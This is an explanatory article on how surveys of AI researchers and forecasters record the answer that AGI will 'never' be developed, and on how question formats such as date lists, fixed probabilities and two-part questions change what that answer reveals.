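# Asking experts and forecasters whether AGI will never be developed

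## What a probability of "never" is and how questions can ask for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive work. People have been asking experts when to expect it for more than fifty years. The earliest poll listed in Müller and Bostrom's own survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), dates from 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. Since then, academics, research institutes and forecasting platforms have put versions of his question to thousands of AI researchers, to people with strong forecasting records and to the general public. Most of the attention goes to the dates, but some respondents answer that AGI will never be developed, and many more give answers that leave room for "never" without mentioning it.

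The share of people who answer "never" varies widely from poll to poll. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of those voting picked "never" from a list of dates for machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In a 2023 survey of authors at leading AI conferences, some respondents had to name the year by which machines would have a 90% chance of outdoing humans at every task. Fewer than 1% of them wrote "never" or something like it, judging from the averages in Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The two polls differ in who answered, when they answered, what they were forecasting and the format of the question. The main question below is how much of the gap the format explains. It could explain a lot, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that different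 framings of the same question produce substantially different results.

### A forecast that levels off

Someone with a view about when AGI will arrive rarely has a single date in mind. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an earlier survey of AI researchers, describes the ideal forecast as a cumulative distribution function: a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. Write *T* for the year in which the milestone arrives. The curve is

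*F*(*t*) = probability that *T* ≤ *t*.

The curve of cumulative probability can rise or stay flat as the years pass, but it cannot fall, because an event that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2060. It need not reach 100%. The probability of never, *p*, is the probability a person puts on the milestone not happening at any date, and the curve climbs towards 1 − *p* and levels off there. If *p* is 30%, the curve levels off at 70%.

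Researchers cannot ask for a whole curve in a survey, so they ask for a few points on it. They can name years and ask for probabilities, or name probabilities and ask for years. The second kind of question sometimes has no answer. If *p* exceeds 10%, *F* never reaches 90%, so the correct reply to "by what year would you see a 90% probability?" is "there is no such year". Even someone who thinks AGI is 89% likely to arrive eventually would have to give this reply, so it does not necessarily reflect dogmatic scepticism.

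The phrase "41% never" can also mislead because it gives the share of people who answered "never", whereas a probability of never describes how likely one person thinks that outcome is. The two figures can be almost unrelated.

### One respondent, five questions

A hypothetical respondent, Ines, can illustrate how the question formats differ. In 2026, she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 75% by 2100. She gives a 15% chance that it will never arrive, which leaves 10% for dates after 2100. Assume that she answers honestly and consistently, and that her cumulative probability rises in a straight line between each of these dates and the next.

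| Format | What Ines answers | What the answer tells an analyst about her 15% |
|---|---|---|
| List of date ranges with a "never" option | Probably "26 to 50 years" | Almost nothing |
| Fixed probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) with a "never" box | 2035, 2060, "never" | It lies between 10% and 50% |
| Fixed years (2035, 2060, 2100) | 10%, 50%, 75% | It is at most 25% |
| Single question: "by 2100?" | 75% | It is at most 25% |
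| Two-part question, first part "before 2100" | 75%; if so, 2052 | It is at most 25% |
| Two-part question, first part "at any date" | 85%; if so, 2055 | It is 15% |

The list of date ranges is the oldest format here and the least informative. Voters at the 2006 conference could choose one of "within 10 years", "between 11 and 25 years", "between 26 and 50 years", "more than 50 years" or "never". Ines has to represent her whole probability curve with one option, and she has no instructions for choosing it. If she goes by her even-odds date, 2060, she ticks "between 26 and 50 years". The wording asked for "the earliest" that machines would have the ability, so she might just as reasonably use her 10% date and tick "within 10 years". If she looks for the range that holds most of her probability, the three middle options are nearly tied, at 24% or 25% each. No rule of this sort leads her to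 "never", so a poll of a hundred people with her forecast would record no votes for "never", although each of them gives it a 15% probability.

A tick for "never" is also hard to interpret, because people with very different probabilities can give the same answer. One person might tick it only if she thinks "never" is more than 50% likely, while another who picks the most likely of five options might tick it at a little over 20%.

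Questions that fix the probabilities and offer a "never" box reveal much more. Müller and Bostrom used this format in 2012–13, asking respondents to select a year from 2012 to 5000 or check "never" for each of 10%, 50% and 90%. Ines gives years for 10% and 50% and checks "never" for 90%. Her curve therefore reaches 50% but stops short of 90%, so *p* is above 10% and no higher than 50%. Of the common formats, only this one can show that she has a sizeable doubt, since the others set only an upper limit on *p*. However, it can miss doubts just below the threshold. A respondent with a 9% probability of never must still name a year for 90%, perhaps an extremely late one, and her doubt then looks like a belief that AGI will take a long time.

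The type of answer box may also matter. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, asks half its respondents for years at the same three probabilities, but they type numbers into text fields. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that some typed "never" or "infinity" anyway. Ines would have to decide for herself that she can type a word where a number is expected. She might do that, leave the field blank, or enter an enormous number.

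When a question fixes the years, no respondent has to write "never". Ines answers 10%, 50% and 75%, which leaves 25% unassigned. She gives 10 points of that to "later than 2100" and 15 to "never", but her answers don't show this split. Someone quite certain that AGI will arrive by 2150 could give the same three answers. The last date a question covers is its horizon, and the answers don't show whether a respondent expects AGI after that date or never.

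The probability someone gives for AGI by a fixed year sets an upper limit on their probability of never, and an earlier year gives a looser limit. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents who received fixed years for one of the survey's two broad milestones gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. For Ines, 40 years ahead is 2066. She would answer about 54% for that year, so an analyst could conclude only that her probability of never is 46% or less.

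Instructions can also encourage respondents to confuse an event not happening by a given date with it never happening. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI will have experiences of its own. Its guidance for fixed-date questions defines 0% as certainty that something is not the case or that "it will never occur". That definition is too strong for a question about a particular year, because a person can be sure that an event won't happen by 2030 and equally sure that it will happen by 2090.

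A single "by 2100" question collects only the last of the fixed-years answers. Ines's answer of 75% still shows that her probability of "never" is at most 25%, but it doesn't show that her probability of AGI rose by 25 points between 2060 and 2100. An analyst who saw that rise could guess that part of the remaining 25% is for AGI arriving after 2100. If the question accepts only yes or no, Ines says yes, and the analyst can no longer put the 25% limit on her probability of "never".

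The two-part question asks whether the event will happen by the horizon and, if so, when. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of experts, the public and "superforecasters", people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026, LEAP asked for the probability of an AGI milestone before 2100 and then for its year, supposing that it occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. Ines would answer 75% to the first part. For the second, she would consider only the futures in which the milestone comes before 2100 and answer about 2052, the year her curve passes half of 75%.

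This is the only format that cleanly separates doubt about *whether* AGI will be developed from doubt about *when*, but the doubt it isolates is still only "not before 2100". If the first part asks about "at any date" instead, Ines answers 85%, which leaves her 15% for "never". However, nobody can ever score an answer about all future time, because there is no date at which "never" has come true, whereas a question with a time limit eventually resolves.

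### Why a timeline changes with the probability of never

Ines now has three median dates: 2060 counting every outcome (including "never"), 2055 if AGI arrives at all, and 2052 if it arrives before 2100. All three are correct reports of the same belief. A reader who sees one without its condition can easily mistake it for another.

The gap between the two dates widens as the probability of never rises. Suppose Ines raises hers from 15% to 40% and shrinks the rest of her curve in proportion. Her "if it happens" date stays at 2055, but her overall median moves from 2060 to about 2093. If she raises her probability of never above 50%, she no longer has an overall median, though her "if it happens" date is still 2055. Two people can therefore disagree about whether to plan for AGI even if they agree on when it would come if it does.

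The heading above the LEAP result in the Forecasting Research Institute's post gives 2050 as the median forecast, without saying that this is conditional on the milestone being reached before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Conditional on it, the median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Someone with exactly those views would put the overall probability by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and would reach even odds in the late 2050s. (The panel's medians need not describe any actual member.)

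### What HLMI, FAOL and AGI mean in the surveys

All of this assumes that respondents know what event they are forecasting. Surveys use three main labels for broad human-level AI, and definitions vary even among surveys that use the same label.

Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for their survey, partly because they expected terms such as "human-level" to provoke resistance. They defined it as AI that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that it might have been better to specify "most".

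ESPAI kept the term HLMI but gave it a stricter definition, under which unaided machines must be able to accomplish *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, except tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses a third definition, AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes manual work.

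Machines that beat human workers at every task, which is ESPAI's milestone, could surely also do most professions as well as a typical human, which is Müller and Bostrom's. A consistent person must therefore give ESPAI's milestone a probability of "never" at least as high as the one she gives Müller and Bostrom's. ESPAI's milestone would never arrive if humans stayed ahead at even one task, while Müller and Bostrom's would be blocked only if machines kept falling short in a great many professions.

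ESPAI also asks about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, respondents' combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, although Grace and colleagues think that reaching one should mean having reached the other or being near it. Nobody knows quite why the dates are so far apart. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Someone who fears a civilisation-ending war is therefore supposed to ignore that risk for HLMI but can count it towards "never" for FAOL.

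LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, and costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. A footnote to the same post instead describes it as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panelists forecast whether more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than whether it will exist. The 20% that the median expert does not assign to this event by 2100 could therefore include AGI after 2100, no AGI ever, a system that nobody sells, and one that the panel declines to recognise.

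Even a question's choice of verb can change the answer. ESPAI asks when its narrower tasks will be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could manage them within a year if it chose to. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019, asks instead when milestones will be "achieved and made public". A lab that reached a milestone in secret would satisfy ESPAI's wording, but would not satisfy the 2019 survey's until the result became public. The 2019 survey also reworded the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that much of the 2019 survey's data is not directly comparable with ESPAI's.

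## "Never" as one option in a list of dates

Donald Michie did not include "never" as an option when he asked 67 computer scientists in 1972 how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". According to Müller and Bostrom, his graph of the results has points at 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. Someone who thought that no computer would ever reach that level could pick "more than 50 years" or leave the question blank. People were discussing this view at the time, since the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in the same year.

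Believers in "never" are therefore counted in Michie's last category, whose size is hard to establish. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the results as a graph, and later writers disagree about the numbers. Müller and Bostrom's table gives 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%, which adds up to only 62%. Stuart, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, gives similar figures, but as numbers of people: 0, 1, 16, 20 and 26, or 63 in all. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, relies on a more readable table that other researchers printed in 1973. He reports that 27% expected such a system within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Sotala's counts convert to 27%, 32% and 41%, so Müller and Bostrom's percentages are almost certainly numbers of people.

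The mislabelling matters because the last category limits how many respondents could have believed in "never". Reading Müller and Bostrom's 25 as a percentage would put the maximum at a quarter of respondents, while reading it as a head count puts it at about 41% of those who answered. The minimum is zero either way. Four of the 67 also seem to have given no answer to this question, and some of them may have found that no option fitted.

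Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out a related problem with such a short list. Someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years might have rounded up to 50. A respondent who thought "never" would also have had to round, but by much more.

### One conference, three shares of "never"

A 2006 vote at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, included "never" among the options, and it tied for first place. The conference marked fifty years since the summer project often treated as the start of AI research. Participants used wireless devices to vote live on 39 multiple-choice questions over three days. The organisers never published the results, but Müller, who had attended, later obtained them with Bostrom, and they printed three of the 12 votes from the first day. All three questions asked for "the earliest" that something would happen.

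| Answer | Machines can simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence" | We understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | We understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | not offered | 5 (6%) | not offered |
| Within 10 years | 6 (5%) | 11 (12%) | 12 (11%) |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 (2%) | 9 (10%) | 15 (14%) |
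| 26 to 50 years | 14 (11%) | 19 (21%) | 24 (22%) |
| More than 50 years | 50 (41%) | 26 (29%) | 44 (40%) |
| Never | 50 (41%) | 19 (21%) | 15 (14%) |
| Votes | 123 | 89 | 110 |

(The options in the middle column had slightly different labels. The last dated one, for instance, was "within the next 100 years or more".)

The share choosing "never" ranged from 14% to 41% across questions asked in the same room on the same day. The most useful comparison is between the questions on simulating intelligence and on the brain's architecture. They had identical lists of options, so the list can't explain why 50 people chose "never" on one and 15 on the other.

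Sceptics dropping out can't fully explain why fewer people said "never" about architecture than about simulation, assuming everyone who voted on architecture had also voted on simulation. The architecture question drew 13 fewer votes. Even if all 13 dropouts had said "never" about simulating intelligence, another 37 people who said the same went on to vote on architecture, where only 15 said "never". At least 22 people must therefore have answered "never" to one question and given a date for the other. The vote on basic operations is weaker evidence, because it drew 34 fewer votes than the one on simulation and dropouts alone could account for its lower figure.

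Those 22 or more people may have been consistent. The two questions about the brain are only about whether people will understand enough to simulate human thought. The question about machines covers learning and *every* other aspect of human intelligence, so a single exception is enough for "never". Trenchard More, who had taken part in the 1956 project, suggested at the conference that machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination. Someone who agreed with him could answer "never" to that question and still expect machines to do nearly everything else people do.

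This audience would also have known the phrase's history. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth project rested on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every aspect of learning "or any other feature of intelligence". Asking about it at Dartmouth fifty years later was close to asking whether the field's founding conjecture was true, and some voters may have answered that question instead of making a forecast.

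Another explanation, which Muehlhauser suggested and AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports, is that some people may have taken the question to be partly about machine consciousness. A voter who thought that a computer could one day do any intellectual work but would never experience anything could then have chosen "never". This would fit the much lower figure for the question about the brain's architecture, which mentions only what people understand. The explanation remains a guess, because nobody asked the voters what they had in mind. If it is right, an unknown part of the 41% has nothing to do with AGI as most later surveys define it, by the work that machines can do.

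The figure also may not represent the opinion of AI experts, though writers cite it that way. Many prominent researchers were in the room, including all the living participants of the 1956 project, but so were a few theoreticians and several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students. Muehlhauser thinks that many of the voters were probably students. Nobody has published the votes by group, so we cannot tell whether the senior researchers were more or less inclined to say "never". The make-up of the room matters less when comparing questions, because largely the same people voted each time.

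### "Never" beside a very wide last range

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, ran a poll with an even shorter list. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his one question to 193 of its fellows, who are recognized for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose "in the next 10 years", 6 (7.5%) chose "in the next 10-25 years", 54 (67.5%) chose "in more than 25 years" and 20 (25%) chose "never".

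Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He added the last two groups together, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeats the total, reporting that 92% thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Etzioni used that phrase for anything more than 25 years away, and it wasn't an option respondents had picked.

One of the 54, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained that Etzioni had misconstrued his answer of "more than 25 years". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell argue that this range was so wide that most people could be expected to choose it. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had already said it would be more than 25 years before there was a 50% chance of even human-level AI. Dafoe and Russell also note that Etzioni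 used the poll to argue that few experts see AI as a threat, although he hadn't asked about threats. They write that his headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable".

They are right that the 92% combines two different groups, the 20 people who said that superintelligence would never come and the 54 who said that it would. BioEdge quotes one respondent who clearly cared about the difference: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." This person belongs in the same range on Etzioni's list as someone who expects superintelligence in 2045.

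But "inevitable" goes too far in the other direction. A fellow who thought superintelligence 60% likely to arrive eventually, and probably late, could sensibly choose "more than 25 years". The poll had no way to record the 40% chance that it would never arrive. In his published response in November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted a personal insult to Bostrom and defended the article as a source of "unique data", but did not address the complaint about how he had grouped the answers.

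The 25% is also a limited guide to views on AGI, because the question was about superintelligence, which is a higher bar. Someone who expects machines to match people but never to far surpass them should answer "never" to that question. If the same 80 fellows had been asked about AGI with the same list, presumably 25% or fewer would have chosen "never".

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, set the last range much later. In early 2017 he surveyed 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of an article about AI on the website The Conversation. He kept Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. According to AI Impacts, the eight options were 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "After 2100" and "Never". Respondents chose from this list three times, for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The survey therefore combined a date list with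 the fixed-probabilities format that Müller and Bostrom had used in 2012–13.

The separate option for "After 2100" is an improvement, because it would have suited Etzioni's commenter, who expected centuries of work. The headline finding of *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) is that experts typically gave dates decades later than non-experts did. For a 90% chance, the median was 2109 among the AI experts, 2118 among the robotics experts and 2060 among the readers. AI Impacts' summary includes these medians but no count of "never" answers by group.

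The medians give only a rough idea of how many experts chose "Never". Both 90% medians, 2109 and 2118, are later than 2100, so more than half of each expert group chose either "After 2100" or "Never". AI Impacts explains that Walsh interpolated the medians between the two nearest dates. "After 2100" is not a date, so the medians presumably depend on a year he assigned to it, and their apparent precision is an artefact of the calculation. If he did assign a year, the median expert in each group chose "After 2100", and the share who chose "Never" could be anything below half.

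### What a vote for "never" can mean

All of these polls except Walsh's asked for a single answer without a probability. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) notes that it is unclear how people interpret such a question about when something will happen, and suggests that they may give the date by which they think it is 50% likely. Respondents who answer this way would choose "never" only if they thought it more than 50% likely, but those who pick the most likely of the five Dartmouth options could choose it while giving it a probability of little more than 20%.

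Someone who read the Dartmouth questions literally would have needed to be much more than 50% sure of "never" to choose it. The questions asked for the *earliest* that machines would have the ability. Someone who is 80% sure that it will never happen can still give an earliest plausible date, so on this reading only people who thought the milestone practically impossible should have chosen "never". (AI Impacts' paraphrase of the question, "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?", leaves out "earliest".) It seems unlikely that about fifty people took the word so strictly, but some may have, and their votes would mean something quite different from the others'.

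Some people may also round a very distant date up to "never". Someone who expects human-level AI in 600 years may feel that "more than 50 years" badly understates her view and that "never" is closer, since in ordinary speech "never" often means "not in any future I need to think about". Etzioni's commenter insisted on "not never", which suggests a temptation to round, though the commenter resisted it. The temptation should be weaker with Walsh's list. People who do not believe in "never" might also choose it for reasons other than rounding, such as protest.

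The Dartmouth figure means very different things under these readings. Suppose every voter chose either the option she thought most likely or the one that contained her median. Then the 50 people who voted "never" each gave it a probability of at least 20%, and the 73 who named a date each gave it at most 50%. The average probability of "never" in the room could have been as high as about 70%, or as low as about 8% if the "never" voters all gave it 20% and everyone else gave it zero. Nothing in the vote makes the headline figure of 41% the best estimate in that range.

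Votes for dates lose information in the same way. John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the 1956 project, told the conference that human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. A vote for "between 26 and 50 years" would have shown that he thought it likely, but the list had no option for showing that he also thought it was not assured.

The vote establishes the position of the middle voter fairly well. Only 23 of the 123 voters named a range within 50 years, so the median vote falls in "more than 50 years" whether an analyst counts the "never" votes as the latest possible answers or excludes them.

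### How the choice of ranges shifts the vote

The way a list divides up future dates can change the number of "never" votes even if nobody's beliefs change. Suppose Omar, a voter at the Dartmouth conference, gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within 25 years, a 20% chance of arriving in the following 25, a 40% chance of arriving later and a 30% chance of never arriving. If he picks the most likely option on the conference's list, he votes for "more than 50 years". If the list instead split that option into "51 to 100 years", to which he gives 22%, and "more than 100 years", to which he gives 18%, he would vote for "never", because at 30% it would be his most likely option.

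If Omar votes by his median instead, splitting the range moves him from "more than 50 years" to "51 to 100 years", not to "never", because his cumulative probability passes 50% within 100 years. So splitting distant dates into more ranges should increase "never" votes only to the extent that people choose the option they think likeliest. Etzioni's list instead put every date after 2041 into one range. Almost anyone who wasn't a firm sceptic would have given that range a probability of 40% or more, which probably kept the share of "never" votes down.

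Omar's beliefs stay fixed in this example, but in practice the list may also affect how likely each option feels. Psychologists use the term partition dependence when people's stated probabilities depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports that people's judgements lean towards giving every listed event the same probability. It suggests that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know.

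Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed a version of the effect in 2003 with questions about the weather. Asking how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two cases, yes and no, and a starting point of one half. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven cases and a starting point of one seventh. The two questions are about the same event, but people gave different answers. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication, describes its results as mostly successful, though it found weaker effects than the original and no consistent support for one of the original studies or for one item in another. In *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, Espinosa (2025), who recommended the replication after review, connects such judgements with situations where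 information is unavailable or too costly to get, which surely include forecasts of AGI decades ahead.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* looks for ways to reduce the bias when people judge a continuous quantity, which a date is. It models a judgement as a weighted combination of the support a person sees for an event and a prior belief. In the simplest case, where the prior gives equal shares to *n* options, the stated probability is

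*r* = (1 − *w*) × *q* + *w*/*n*,

where *q* is the probability the person would give without the bias and *w* is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. Take someone whose *q* for "never" is 10%, and suppose *w* is 0.3 (a figure chosen only for illustration). If the options are just "some day" and "never", she says 22%. With five options, as at Dartmouth, she says 13%, and with Walsh's eight she says about 11%. Adding date ranges shrinks her "never", even though the new ranges only divide up the same future.

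*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) derives a similar shift from a different motive. In its model, people want to report something close to their underlying belief but also prefer to remain noncommittal, which moves their reports towards an even spread. The model is designed to let an analyst infer the underlying beliefs from the reports. That would be useful for AGI surveys, but someone would first have to collect answers suited to the model.

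These results concern probabilities that people state, but the polls counted votes, so the bias does not carry over directly. The formula shrinks every option's probability by the same factor and adds the same amount to each, so the most likely option stays the most likely. A person who votes for that option therefore votes as she would have without the bias. If she votes by her median instead, the bias can only *reduce* votes for "never" on a list of three or more options. For example, someone who would otherwise give "never" 55% gives it about 45% on a five-option list with the same *w*, and her vote moves to the last range of dates.

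Partition dependence is therefore a poor explanation for high shares of "never" in these polls. Etzioni's respondents did not spread their votes evenly across his four options. Exactly a quarter chose "never", but the other three options drew 0%, 7.5% and 67.5%. Splitting and merging ranges, as with Omar, is the more plausible way for a list to affect votes. The size of that effect is unknown because each pollster gave every respondent the same list. A pollster could easily test it by asking random halves of one sample the same question, with "more than 50 years" as a single option for one half and as several for the other, and comparing the votes for "never".

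## What "never" means at 10%, 50% and 90%

Choosing "never" from a list of dates doesn't show how strongly a respondent believes it. In 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom gauged this better by asking about three levels of probability. They told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, then asked by what year HLMI (which they defined as AI that can do most human professions) would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. Respondents could answer "never" to each. Of the 170 responses, 2 (1.2%) gave "never" at 10%, 7 (4.1%) at 50% and 28 (16.5%) at 90%.

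"Never" means something different in each of the three boxes, so the largest of these figures is not the share of experts who think HLMI will never come.

### Four groups of respondents

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups and got answers from 31% of them.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2080 |
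| Participants in two conferences on AGI in Oxford, 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2075 |

(The medians leave out everyone who clicked "never".)

The two groups with the highest response rates had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, so they knew who was running the survey. People from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the responses. Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that AI research should return to building general intelligence, whereas the philosophy group was often critical of large claims for easy progress. The philosophers presumably clicked "never" more often, but the paper reports those clicks only for all four groups combined, so readers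 can't tell how a less enthusiastic mix would have answered.

The 170 responses also come from slightly fewer than 170 people, because anyone in two groups received one questionnaire but Müller and Bostrom counted the answer in both. The same person could conceivably have made both clicks on "never" at 10%.

Some firm sceptics probably didn't answer. The invitation had asked people to respond even if they thought the exercise futile or misguided, but Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, refused, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out what other non-respondents believed, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random from the philosophers and the most-cited authors and pressed them by email to answer. Three did, and their dates didn't suggest that non-respondents expected HLMI later.

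That check has little bearing on "never" because it compared the mean and median years of the new and earlier answers, and "never" has no year. Some of the 25 people who still did not reply may also have shared Dreyfus's view.

### How to read the three counts

As the example of Ines showed, a coherent "never" at 90% means only that the respondent puts the probability that HLMI will never be developed above 10%. By the same reasoning, "never" at 50% means that this probability is above 50%, and "never" at 10% means that it is above 90%. "Never" at 10% therefore expresses the strongest doubt. Almost anyone who takes HLMI at all seriously can name a year by which it has a 10% chance, so only someone close to certain that it won't happen would answer "never" at 10%.

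A coherent person who clicks "never" at 10% must also click it at 50% and 90%, since a probability that never reaches 10% never reaches the higher figures either. The 28 people with "never" at 90% therefore include the 7 who had it at 50%, and those 7 include the 2 who had it at 10%. Subtracting sorts all 170 into separate groups:

| Where the respondent clicked "never" | Responses | Probability of never |
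|---|---|---|
| At 10%, 50% and 90% | 2 | 90% to 100% |
| At 50% and 90% | 5 | 50% to 90% |
| At 90% only | 21 | 10% to 50% |
| Nowhere | 142 | 0% to 10% |

Three-quarters of the people who clicked "never" at 90% named a year by which they thought HLMI would be as likely as not to exist, so it is wrong to describe them as thinking that HLMI will never come. That description fits at most the 7 respondents (4.1%) who thought "never" more likely than not. It fits only 2 (1.2%) if it means people who are practically sure.

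The 142 who didn't click the box could each still have given "never" a probability of up to 10%.

### Limits on the average

The groups also put limits on the average probability of never. For the lowest possible average, give everyone the bottom of their range:

(2 × 90% + 5 × 50% + 21 × 10% + 142 × 0%) / 170 ≈ 3.8%.

For the highest, give everyone the top:

(2 × 100% + 5 × 90% + 21 × 50% + 142 × 10%) / 170 ≈ 18.4%.

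This range is far narrower than the one for the 2006 Dartmouth vote, where the average could have been from about 8% to about 70%, but it is still wide enough to change how to read the result. An average of 4% would mean that these respondents mostly disagreed about *when* HLMI would come, while 18% would mean that they also had a fair amount of doubt about whether it would.

The 142 people who did not click "never" at all account for more than half of the remaining uncertainty, the gap between 3.8% and 18.4%, because there are so many of them, while the two firmest sceptics account for almost none. If Müller and Bostrom had also asked for the year of a 99% chance, and all 142 had named one, the highest possible average would have fallen from 18.4% to 10.8%.

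The calculation assumes that all 170 people answered every part of the question. The published percentages were calculated out of 170, since 28 out of 170 is 16.5%, but that doesn't show that everyone answered every part. Anyone who left all three fields blank would be counted among the 142 people whose doubt is assumed to be at most 10%, though their actual doubt could be anything. Each such person would raise the upper limit by about half a percentage point.

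The calculation also takes every year at face value. Among the Greek respondents, the answers for 90% had a mean of 2292 and a standard deviation of 675 years. With 2012 as the earliest possible answer, those figures require at least one person to have chosen a year well past 3000. That person may have been 90% confident of HLMI by then. But someone might also enter a very late year because they had serious doubts and found "never" too strong a word. In that case, their probability of never is above 10%, and the calculation wrongly puts it below.

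### How people used "never" on earlier forms

The larger assumption is that people use the boxes coherently, so that "never" at 90% means "I am less than 90% sure that AGI will ever be developed". The form did not explain this. Two slightly earlier projects asked about the same three probabilities but let people write their answers freely, and those answers give some idea of how people respond.

For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled participants at a January 2011 conference on machine intelligence and collected 35 paper forms. They also used the abbreviation HLMI, but for "human-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machine intelligence that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They invited participants who believed that "such a milestone will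 never be reached" to answer "never".

That invitation is a little misleading. Someone who is 80% confident that the milestone will be reached doesn't believe it will never happen, yet "never" is her correct answer at 90%. If she follows the instruction literally, she has to invent a year. This wording should therefore produce fewer "never" answers at 90% than coherent respondents would give.

Some people still used the word in the graded way. Sandberg and Bostrom report that two of the 35 responses implied that HLMI was impossible and that three implied an eventual probability of between 50% and 90%. They, too, interpreted a "never" according to the probability it was given for. If the other 30 people named a year for every probability, the average probability of never is between 6.0% and 18.6%, by the same arithmetic as before. This is close to the later survey's range, but the agreement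 is weak evidence because two or three people more or fewer would shift the figures noticeably, and Sandberg and Bostrom call the poll informal and its respondents self-selected.

Alexander Kruel, who posted on the community blog LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing similar questions to experts in 2011. He also asked the blog's readers in a post called *Survey: Risks from AI*, using Sandberg and Bostrom's question with the invitation to say "never". The readers weren't a sample of experts, but several explained their answers.

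One reader wrote "2030 / 2050 / never" and explained that there was around a 10% chance that too few people would ever want HLMI enough to "pull it off". The calculation assumes almost exactly this use of "never", and 10% is right at its threshold. Another reader had the same kind of doubt, but wrote a sentence about not being 90% sure that HLMI would ever be developed instead of using the word "never". A third gave 2025 and 2040 for the lower probabilities and "No prediction" for 90%, because they distrusted their ability to judge the unlikely outcomes. A fourth, in a self-described "skeptical and contrarian mood", answered the whole question with a single "Never" and dismissed AI as a cargo cult.

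The reader with a 10% doubt and the one who thought AI impossible both answered "never", and only the percentages at which they gave that answer distinguish them. Readers with moderate doubts expressed them in different ways. It is hard to guess how the reader who answered "No prediction" would have filled in Müller and Bostrom's form. Answering "never" would have overstated what that reader claimed to know, and giving a year would have hidden the uncertainty.

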